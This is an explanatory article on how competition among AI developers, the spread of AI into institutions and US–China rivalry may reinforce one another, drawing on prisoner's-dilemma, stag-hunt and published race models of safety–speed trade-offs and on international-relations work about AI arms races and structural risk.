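# How AI competition, the spread of AI into institutions and geopolitical rivalry reinforce one another

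## The three pressures and what it means for them to compound

AI governance means steering how people build and use artificial intelligence through laws, company policies, technical standards and agreements between states. Much of its literature concerns three pressures. Companies compete to build the most capable models. Businesses, public bodies and armed forces adopt AI for routine work and decisions. States, above all the United States and China, compete for security, wealth and influence, and many of their leaders see AI as a way to gain all three. Some writers argue that these pressures compound, meaning that they strengthen each other and together do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. If they are right, a government that relieves one pressure may find that the other two build it up again. The claim belongs to a wider group of arguments about structural risk, which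 is danger that comes from people's incentives rather than from a single accident or malicious user.

### The pressures and the six links between them

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, gives a simple example of the race between developers. One company trims its safety testing to release a model sooner, and its competitors then feel pressure to do the same. Every company ends up spending less on safety than it would like, while their relative positions hardly change.

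Deployment spread, the adoption of AI by institutions, has quickly followed adoption by individuals. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports that 39 to 45 percent of adults were using generative AI five to six years after the first usable product. Personal computers took 22 years to reach a similar share of households, and electric service took 26. Firms lag behind their own workers in adopting AI, as they did with personal computers and electricity.

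A good example of geopolitical rivalry is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 recommendation to Congress to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). AGI is AI able to do most or all of the economically and militarily relevant thinking work that people do.

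Each pressure can act on the other two, which makes six one-way links. Rivalry affects developers largely through the rules that governments write or decline to write. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on "Winning the AI Race" in 2025, he said that the United States would beat China by out-innovating it, not by imposing European-style regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats this as a central American argument for light rules. According to a Reuters report relayed by Qi (2026) in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, House Speaker Mike Johnson argued similarly in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. The link is well documented in rule-makers' own statements, but it is harder to tell how much the rivalry changes the rules. The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?*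 (2026) says the AI industry has used the China argument for years to hold off regulation. If so, some of those rules would have stayed unwritten even without the rivalry.

Rivalry also speeds up deployment, most of all in armed forces. Rendall and colleagues expect a race between the superpowers to accelerate the automation of warfare and give leaders less time to make decisions in a crisis. They worry that automation could extend to nuclear weapons. Several nations have given assurances against this, but the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and a weaker state that is losing ground might find the idea attractive.

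The developer race, in turn, pushes AI into use. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists' judgments, expects market forces to make firms release and promote models even when they know that serious harm is likely. The forecast rests on an analogy with car makers and chemical companies, industries where this behavior is familiar. The race can also worsen relations between states. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes three steps: a race to develop AI raises international tension, almost any event then sets off a conflict, and the conflict becomes a war.

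Deployment feeds money back to developers, as revenue from customers and as investment from people who expect more customers. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* reports that American private investment in AI rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025. That rise is consistent with deployment attracting investment but doesn't establish it, because better models would attract both users and investors even if neither group influenced the other.

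Finally, deployment can intensify rivalry. Once armed forces rely on AI, each government has to guess how much the other side has gained from it. Inspectors cannot count software's abilities the way they count planes and missiles, and Rendall and colleagues point out that existing tests of those abilities are imprecise. Two governments may therefore reach different conclusions about who is stronger. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) identifies another route, in which wars among smaller powers spread military AI and encourage arms racing. It judges both likely to intensify, but calls the resulting increase in the chance of a great-power war uncertain and possibly modest.

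### A technology with many uses

The pressures are hard to keep apart partly because AI is a general-purpose technology. The standard definition, given by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg in 1995, is a technology that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts people to invent other things that use it. Electricity and the computer are the usual examples, and *AI and the Two Margins of Work* classes AI with them. A model that summarises contracts for a bank can also summarise intelligence reports for an army. A government therefore has both military and commercial reasons to want its industry to lead, and it may be hard to write a limit on a model's military use that doesn't also affect its commercial use.

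General-purpose technologies also take time to produce benefits. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of how firms use ChatGPT, concludes that adoption is only the beginning of deployment, since firms still have to learn where the tool belongs in their work. So the links may take effect at different speeds. A subscription raises a developer's revenue immediately, but an institution may not depend on the tool for years.

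### Two dilemmas

The standard explanation for why sensible people keep up a race that leaves them all worse off is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. In the table below, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to test a model fully or cut testing short. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. For now, only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

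| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A cuts testing | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests fully, A gets 3 for testing fully and 4 for cutting testing. If B cuts testing, A gets 1 for testing fully and 2 for cutting. A does better by cutting in both cases, and so does B, so each gets 2 when both could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T (temptation) is the payoff for cutting testing while the other tests fully (4 in the table), R (reward) is the payoff when both test fully (3), P (punishment) is the payoff when both cut (2), and S is the payoff for testing fully while the other cuts (1).

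The result is less bleak when the same players meet again and again. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and the pair did not cheat throughout. The mathematician John Nash, commenting on the experiment, described a strategy that can sustain cooperation when the game has no fixed end, in which a player cooperates until the other cheats once, then cheats for ever. Take the payoffs in the table as amounts, and let p be the chance that another round follows. Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1−p) and cheating now is worth 4 + 2p/(1−p), so cooperation is at least as good whenever p is one half or more. Beliefs about first-mover advantage, the extra gain to whoever reaches a technology before its rivals, therefore matter a great deal. A developer who thinks that the first company to build AGI will win everything expects few further rounds, so the threat of later punishment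 does less to deter cheating.

The developers may instead be in a stag hunt, which Jervis contrasts with the prisoner's dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Hunters who work together catch a stag, but any one of them can run off after a rabbit. Each hunter prefers joint success and leaves only for fear that the others will. The 4s in the table could be lowered to 2.5 because a company that wins with an unsafe model may suffer the disaster along with everybody else. The table would then describe a stag hunt, and each developer would test fully if it trusted the other to do so. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust is not enough, and somebody has to penalize cheating. Researchers have built formal race models around this choice since 2013.

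Fear can drive states to compete even when they are not tempted by gain. In a security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1950, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and prompt them to respond. Jervis contrasts this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the people next door. Between the world wars, Britain wanted a navy large enough to protect its shipping. It did not want to make Japan insecure, but a navy of that size was bound to threaten any state with a coast or colonies. AI can create the same problem, since a system that finds weaknesses in software can help a state repair its own networks or break into a rival's.

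In Jervis's account, the dilemma depends mainly on how much a state would lose by holding back while its rival does not. States that can survive a rival's temporary lead can wait and see. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while, whereas supporters thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. People who disagree about slowing AI often disagree about how much harm would come from holding back while a rival does not.

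### Adding up, amplifying and running away

Arguments about compounding often fail to distinguish three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that harms add up, so a country with careless developers, overly hasty adoption and an arms race suffers the sum of the three harms. A stronger claim is that harms amplify each other, so each problem is worse because the others exist. The strongest is that harms grow without limit until something outside intervenes, because each round of mutual reinforcement is at least as large as the last.

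A toy calculation shows the difference, using illustrative numbers that don't come from data. Suppose each pressure starts at a level of 1 and gains a fraction *a* of the level of each of the other two. By symmetry, all three settle at the same level x, where x = 1 + 2ax, so x = 1/(1−2a).

| Assumption | Developer race | Deployment spread | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links (a = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
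| Weak links (a = 0.2) | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Strong links (a = 0.4) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| a = 0.4, without the link from deployment spread to rivalry | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| a = 0.5 | no finite level | no finite level | no finite level |

With no links between the three pressures, their harms add up to 3. With links of strength *a* = 0.4, they total 15, five times as much. The total stays finite because each round of influence adds only 80 percent of what the previous round added (1, then 0.8, then 0.64). At *a* = 0.5, every round adds as much as the last, so the total grows without limit. Near that point, the result is very sensitive to *a*. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.45 doubles the level of each pressure from 5 to 10, so a modest error in estimating the links' strength produces a large error in estimating the harm.

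In the fourth row, cutting one of the six links lowers all three pressures, because weaker rivalry adds less to the other two. This includes the developer race, which the cut link did not affect directly. Even at a = 0.5, the same cut stops the runaway, and the levels settle at 6, 6 and 4.

The claims call for different evidence. To show that harms add up, a researcher can measure each one separately and find that the total is no greater than their sum. To show amplification, a researcher has to compare cases where one pressure is present with and without another. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites a finding of this kind from the history of war, that arms races are most dangerous within an existing rivalry, where they are associated with a markedly higher probability of war. This is a correlation, and rivals who expect to fight have their own reasons to arm, but the comparison is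 the right one. Amplification does not require a feedback loop, in which an effect acts back on its own cause. If rivalry intensified competition among developers but that competition had no effect on rivalry, the developers would still cause more harm than they would have without the rivalry.

Runaway growth requires a strong loop. An analyst would have to show that influence passes all the way round and comes back undiminished, and a rising curve does not prove this. In the toy model with a = 0.4, the level climbs from 1 to 1.8 to 2.44 to 2.95 before it flattens out, and anyone who saw only those four figures might well predict disaster. It is more useful to check whether the steps are shrinking, as they are here.

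### Links that dampen

One pressure does not necessarily strengthen another. Signs of danger can make developers more careful, as when OpenAI dropped a planned release in September 2026 (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Two months later its competitor Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A government competing with China can also slow releases. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. Competition may sometimes reward developers for being careful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario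 Amodei, calls this a "race to the top", and Constantin (2026), in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*, reports his example of a model that the company held back for four months. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, sees a related change in China, where the industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

In the toy model, a negative link lowers the pressures more than a missing one does. Suppose a stays at 0.4 but wider deployment restrains developers, perhaps because failures in products with millions of users are costly, and this one link becomes −0.4. The developer race then falls from 5 to 1, and the other two pressures fall to about 2.3. Real restraints may be weaker than that, because their strength can depend on the pressures they oppose. According to The News International, Amodei qualified his own call for restraint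 in September 2026, saying that the United States can slow down only so far as China does not catch up.

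## 2013 to 2022: Mathematical models of a race that trades safety for speed

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer either tests fully or cuts testing short. Real developers can cut a little or a lot, and how much they cut may depend on their own skill, their rivals' skill and how much they would mind losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of this choice that is simple enough to solve by hand. They wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016, and researchers were still building on it ten years later.

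### Skill, safety and enmity

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c*, with all values between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster, because the other teams never finish their AIs.

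A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Abandoning all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, which can easily decide the race when μ is 0.5 but rarely does when μ is 10.

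Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position, since they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Both teams choose the same *s*, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won half its races anyway, and each of those wins now carries an extra ε chance of disaster, which costs it ε/2. The two teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

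se/μ = 1/2, so s = μ/(2e)

With μ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose a safety level of s = 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose full safety, that payoff would double to 0.5, but either team could then gain by reducing its own safety. With *n* teams, each wins only 1/n of the time and so has fewer wins that a disaster could ruin, which lowers safety to μ/(en).

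### The curse of too much information

Teams usually know more than this. If each of two teams knows its own capability but not its rival's, it chooses a safety level of s = c/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. Stronger teams use part of their advantage to be safer, so the teams' scores end up closer together. A team can then overtake more rivals with a small cut in safety, so cutting safety is more tempting.

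If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the level of enmity, or full safety if its lead is larger than *e*. If it were any safer, the laggard would gain by undercutting it. For example, with enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses 0.4. The laggard could catch up only by dropping its own safety to 0.2. Winning at that level would be worth 0.2 to the laggard, the same as letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5).

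The next table gives the chance of disaster for two pairs of teams under these rules, with μ = 1 and e = 1.

| What the teams know | Capabilities 0.7 and 0.5 | Capabilities 0.9 and 0.1 | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 65% | 55% | 67% |
| Both capabilities | 80% | 20% | 67% |

Public information makes the unequal pair much safer, because the laggard has no hope of winning and the leader can be careful and still win, but it makes the closely matched pair much more dangerous. Having no information is safest on average, a result that Armstrong and colleagues found surprising and called a curse of too much information.

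The other results come from varying the number of teams, the enmity and μ.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every column, most of all when the teams know nothing. Adding teams generally increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, disaster occurs 4.0 percent of the time with five teams and 4.7 percent with two.

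In the last row, public information is more dangerous than private information. When capabilities are private, a reckless winner appears only if both teams are weak, and the chance of that falls with the square of μ. When they are public, the leader needs only one close rival to become reckless, and the chance of that falls in proportion to μ. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that rivals should build trust, share discoveries and merge their projects. They were less sure about secrecy, since it can protect against the curse but also destroys trust.

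### When information helps

The rule that the highest score always wins leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added it. They model two states developing a dangerous military technology. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, the chance that state A beats state B is

exp(m·k_A) / (exp(m·k_A) + exp(m·k_B))

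where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time when *m* is 1, 73 percent when it is 10 and 99 percent when it is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns back into the original one.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of victory more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In the paper's main example (μ = 1.44, enmity 0.9), public information is the most dangerous case when *m* is above about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. Below that, private information is more dangerous. Luck matters more in these races, so a leader with a close rival gains little from cutting corners, and both states quickly become careful. States that can't see each other adjust more slowly. The curse therefore applies to decisive races between enemies, not to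 technology races in general.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States raced to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had discovered that the Soviet Union had 4. Credible disclosure might have prevented this race. But the case fits the theory only loosely, because it concerns the size of an arsenal rather than the care taken in building it. The paper also has only one case for each combination of openness and closeness.

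The atomic bomb is a better match. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments could forecast how long a bomb would take. Secrecy and spending rose, and the United States went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists still worried about igniting the atmosphere. Confidence that success was near may have been enough to make the race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the risk.

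These models describe what happens when a team learns how capable its rival is. Whether a team can see its rival slow down is a separate question. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that advance at full speed until each decides to stop for good. The danger depends on how far the leader has gone. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go past a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If the delay in finding out is long enough, the firms can get stuck in an equilibrium where neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

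Even here, openness does not always help. When the firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster news can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The curse of 2013 is thus a weak argument against monitoring a slowdown, because it comes from a model in which each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react.

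### Close rivals and frustrated laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a race that runs over many rounds. Two states are learning about a technology such as an AI weapon. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up each round. In every round, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology that its knowledge allows. Until it reaches level 3, its newest version is more likely to win than the version one level below, but also more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 it has mastered the technology and runs no risk. The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −*e*. A disaster gives both states −1, which is always worse than losing.

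Closely matched rivals are dangerous in this model when enmity is moderate. Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. The laggard can compete only by deploying the newest version it knows, at high risk, so it prefers to wait. Once it reaches level 2, it can deploy the older, weaker version at a much lower risk. Deploying is now worthwhile for the laggard, and the leader faces the same choice, so both states deploy and the total danger rises.

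High enmity can reverse the result. If losing is nearly as bad as a disaster, and the weaker version has a reasonable chance of winning, the laggard deploys at once. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the laggard can get the same performance with less risk. Stafford and colleagues compare this with runners near the end of a race. Those who are neck and neck may not risk being caught cheating, and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind can still win by cheating, and only by cheating.

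The paper multiplies enmity by the chance that the weaker version settles the race in one attempt, through either victory or disaster. If the product is no more than twice the risk of a cautious deployment, both states wait for full mastery and there is no danger. For example, if a cautious deployment carries a 1 percent risk and the chance of settling the race is 12.5 percent, the states wait as long as enmity is 0.16 or less. Above that level, a tie is more dangerous than a gap until enmity passes a second threshold, after which a gap is more dangerous. The proof assumes that cautious deployment is quite safe, that full deployment is moderately risky, and that knowledge grows either slowly or quickly. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, summarizes the paper as a warning about closely matched competitors, which omits the danger from a frustrated laggard.

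### When safety research backfires

In the model of Stafford and colleagues, better safety knowledge makes each deployment less likely to cause a disaster, but it also makes states more willing to deploy. Economists call this greater willingness risk compensation.

In the paper's low-enmity example (e = 0.3), one state leads and the other lags. If deploying the newest version carries a 21 percent risk, both states can settle on waiting, and they deploy the cautious version only if the laggard draws level. Calculated round by round with the paper's settings, the total chance of disaster is about 4 percent. If engineers reduce the risk of the newest version to 16 percent, the only equilibrium left is for both states always to deploy their newest version, and the total chance of disaster rises to about 17 percent. Further reductions in risk lower the total, but even a risk of 6 percent per deployment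 leaves it at about 6 percent, above the original 4 percent.

The 4 percent figure assumes that the states settle on the safest available equilibrium. If they were already deploying recklessly at 21 percent, the improvement would have helped. The paper proves the backfire effect for tied states and relies on numerical calculations for a leader and a laggard.

Safety research does not backfire when states are already deploying the newest version at every stage, because it cannot lead them to deploy more. States are more likely to be doing this when enmity is high. A safety advance can also be large enough to outweigh the extra deployment it encourages. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back small advances until they add up to a large one, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. *The IAEA Solution*, a companion model,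 considers a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

In these calculations, reducing enmity never increases the danger, but it makes small safety advances more likely to backfire, because friendlier rivals start out more cautious and so have more room to become less careful. This result is hard to apply to frontier developers, who have already released their products to millions of people. It applies more naturally to uses that governments still hold back from, such as weapons that fire without human approval.

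### When rules help and when they hurt

A government that wants to make developers more careful also has to know whether the race needs correcting. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied this question in *To regulate or not* using evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating the best move. In their model, developers race in pairs through a series of rounds. Each pair shares a fixed market income in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Safe developers pay for precautions. Unsafe developers skip them and move *v* times as fast, but with probability *d* they suffer a disaster and lose everything. Some developers always play safe, some never do, and some start safe and then copy their opponent's last move.

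In a short race, the final prize matters far more than income earned along the way. Two safe developers each get half the prize on average. Two unsafe developers also split the prize, but they get it *v* times sooner and keep it with probability 1 − *d*. Safety is better for both when 1 > *v*(1 − *d*), or *d* > 1 − 1/*v*. But an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe development spreads unless *d* is even higher, above 1 − 1/(3*v*).

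If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78, and they divide short races into three zones:

| Chance of disaster for an unsafe developer | What is best for developers as a group | What spreads | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Speed | Speed | Harmful |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safety | Speed | Helpful |
| Above 0.78 | Safety | Safety | None |

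Adding competitors widens the middle zone until the zone in which developers choose safety unaided disappears. In long races, however, developers can play safe to protect their regular income even when the group would benefit from more risk, and Han and colleagues then recommend less monitoring. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, a 2022 overview, reports a follow-up result that unconditional penalties can suppress useful innovation in a short race, and links this to over-regulation.

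Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average payoff and include only the harm a disaster does to them. If a disaster also harmed the public, enforcing safety would become worthwhile at a lower level of risk, so the case against regulation is weaker than it appears in the table.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) later tested a similar game on 338 people, who raced in pairs. Unsafe moves were 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and the maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent. The short-race formula's threshold of 0.78 lies between the two higher levels, yet participants were about equally reckless at both. The games differ, so this doesn't refute the formula, but it suggests that people respond less to the size of the risk than the theory assumes.

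Participants were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. They also tended to take more risks when behind, although that result was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. Both patterns came from exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed, and volunteers playing a game are in a very different position from a company's board. Still, a race to the bottom requires competitors to take more risks when their rivals do, and the participants showed that tendency.

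### Which links the models contain

None of the four models represents companies, their customers and rival states as separate actors. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model could be companies or countries. Han and colleagues mention businesses, nations and regions. In the other two models, states develop and use the technology themselves. The table below shows which of the six links between the developer race, the spread of deployment and rivalry each model contains.

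| Model | Links | Held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Rivalry to developer race, if enmity between teams stands for rivalry between states | Enmity, number of teams, range of capability |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Rivalry to developer race | Enmity, each state's capability, decisiveness, number of states |
| Stafford and colleagues | Rivalry to deployment; developer race to deployment | Enmity, speed of learning |
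| Han and colleagues | Deployment to developer race | Market income, final prize, chance of detection |

The first three models leave out adoption by third parties. Stafford and colleagues do model deployment, but only by the two racers, who learn nothing from a failed attempt. Han and colleagues include customers in the form of market income, and customers refuse an unsafe product when someone exposes it. But the amount customers spend is fixed, so better products don't attract more of them and a disaster doesn't drive them away from AI as a whole. Han and colleagues acknowledge that public trust and talk of a race could affect the outcome, but leave both for later work.

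Their model also gives reason to doubt the usual assumption that revenue makes developers race harder. In a long race, where income from customers outweighs the final prize, developers have that income to lose. With the paper's numbers and a 10 percent chance of detection, developers who always play safe do better than those who never do once the risk of disaster passes about 56 percent, compared with 78 percent in a short race. Deployment could therefore restrain the race, unless investors treat growing revenue as a sign that the final prize is larger too.

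In these models, neither the race between developers nor the deployment of AI affects rivalry. The modeller sets a value for enmity at the start, and nothing that happens in the race can change it. Without a feedback loop through rivalry, the models can't show that the three pressures drive each other upwards.

These models can show amplification. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with μ = 1.5 and teams that know nothing about capabilities, two teams with enmity of 0.5 face no risk. Doubling either the number of teams or the enmity raises the risk to 25 percent. Doubling both raises it to 62.5 percent, more than the two separate increases combined. With μ = 1, however, the same changes raise the risk to 50, 50 and 75 percent, so the joint increase is less than the sum. Harms that compound in a fairly safe race may not compound in one that is already dangerous, because a probability can't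 exceed 100 percent.

The same model can include a feedback loop. With enmity of 0.6 and μ = 1, two teams face a 17 percent risk of disaster. If each side resents the danger the other creates, enmity might rise above its starting level by 0.4 times the current risk. Higher enmity would then raise the risk further, until enmity settled at about 0.72 and the risk at 31 percent. The 0.4 is invented and the result depends heavily on it, so researchers would have to measure how much a dangerous race worsens relations between states before they could use such a model.

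Newer models are more detailed but do not combine the three pressures. Two-country models include one from RAND and another in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), where each state chooses to race or to pause. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons companies race: each wants the prize for arriving first, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. Labs in Gan's model also race harder when there are more of them. But the model leaves income from customers out of the labs' payoff, and Gan studies customers and competition between countries in separate companion papers.

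## 2018 to 2021: Is AI an arms race, and who is responsible for its dangers?

In the race models, the modeller chooses a number for the enmity between teams. Scholars of international relations study where enmity comes from, and around 2018 several asked whether AI would add to it. Political leaders were already describing AI as a contest. In September 2017 Russian President Vladimir Putin said that the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China published a strategy that year to "build China's first mover advantage". Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, took such statements as signs of a growing belief that AI would be critical to national power. In 2019 Andrew Yang, an American presidential candidate, said in a debate that the United States was potentially "losing the AI arms race to China", according to Foreign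 Policy (2019).

### Talk of a race

Statements like these might do harm even if nobody is racing yet. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated talk of a race as a danger separate from an actual race. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and states were announcing plans to lead. The dangers they discussed include cutting corners on safety and governance, and a higher risk of conflict. They also considered how researchers could respond, and how to describe the rush to build powerful AI in ways that encourage collaboration.

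The stag hunt shows how talk alone could start a race. In the earlier example, each developer gets 3 if both test fully and 2 if both cut testing. If only one cuts, it gets 2.5 and the other gets 1. A developer who thinks its rival will test fully with probability *q* therefore expects 1 + 2*q* from testing and 2 + 0.5*q* from cutting, so it tests only if *q* is above two-thirds. If speeches and headlines lower its estimate from 70 to 60 percent, it cuts testing, although its rival has done nothing new. The rival may reason the same way, and the prediction of a race comes true. In a prisoner's dilemma, the talk would change nothing, because each developer cuts testing whatever it expects the other to do.

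It is hard to tell how often this happens, because leaders who already intend to race also have reason to talk about one. To isolate the effect of the talk, a researcher would need cases where it changed but the underlying competition did not. Horowitz thought race talk could also be useful, since comparing AI to the space race might help get a slow bureaucracy moving. Essays collected by the Bennett School (2026) still challenge the picture of AI as a contest that one side must lose.

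### What a country gains by being first

Whether states have good reason to hurry depends partly on how long a lead would last. Horowitz applied his adoption capacity theory to this question for narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks such as recognizing objects in drone footage. The theory holds that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on its cost and on how much an armed force must reorganize to use it. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its navy was committed to battleships and used the planes mainly to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and gained far more from them. A country can therefore lead in AI research and still lose military power to a rival that uses AI better.

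Horowitz wrote that military AI would spread quickly if it relied on commercial technology, because companies everywhere would have reason to copy it, as happened with railways in the 19th century. Leads would then be short, and many countries would compete. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) similarly predicted many AI arms races rather than a single one between the United States and China. Horowitz also considered military systems that may have no civilian equivalent, such as software that coordinates a whole battle. Rivals would find these harder to copy, and the cost of computing power could exclude most countries. The first to adopt them would then have a larger and more lasting advantage.

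Horowitz expected a security dilemma whether AI spread quickly or slowly. States fear a lead they cannot close if copying is slow, and feel they have to race just to keep up if it is fast. Because progress in software is hard to observe, each state also tends to assume the worst about its rivals. Deployment can therefore intensify rivalry even when being first brings little lasting benefit. The pressure should still be weaker when copying is fast, because a state that falls behind can catch up, and on Jervis's account a state that can survive a rival's temporary lead has less need to react.

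AGI would change this calculation if the first country to build it could stop others from catching up. Horowitz thought such a large lead was unlikely. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility more seriously because AI that speeds up AI research could improve very quickly. They note, however, that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), security scholars debate whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself.

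### Accident, misuse and structure

If an AI system developed in a hurry causes a disaster, it may be unclear who is responsible. In the late 2010s, analysts usually sorted AI dangers into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where somebody uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective to examine how technology changes people's incentives and how those incentives change the technology.

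Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent interpretation this helped cause the First World War. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, so the older categories of accident and misuse don't cover the example. They suggest asking whether the risk would fall if one person behaved differently. If it would hardly change, the cause is structural. They compare the problem to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

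AI can change people's incentives. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state track its rival's submarines and mobile missiles, the rival might feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, before it lost those weapons. AI would then make nuclear war more likely even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent, but they add that unfounded worries could still make states quick to fire.

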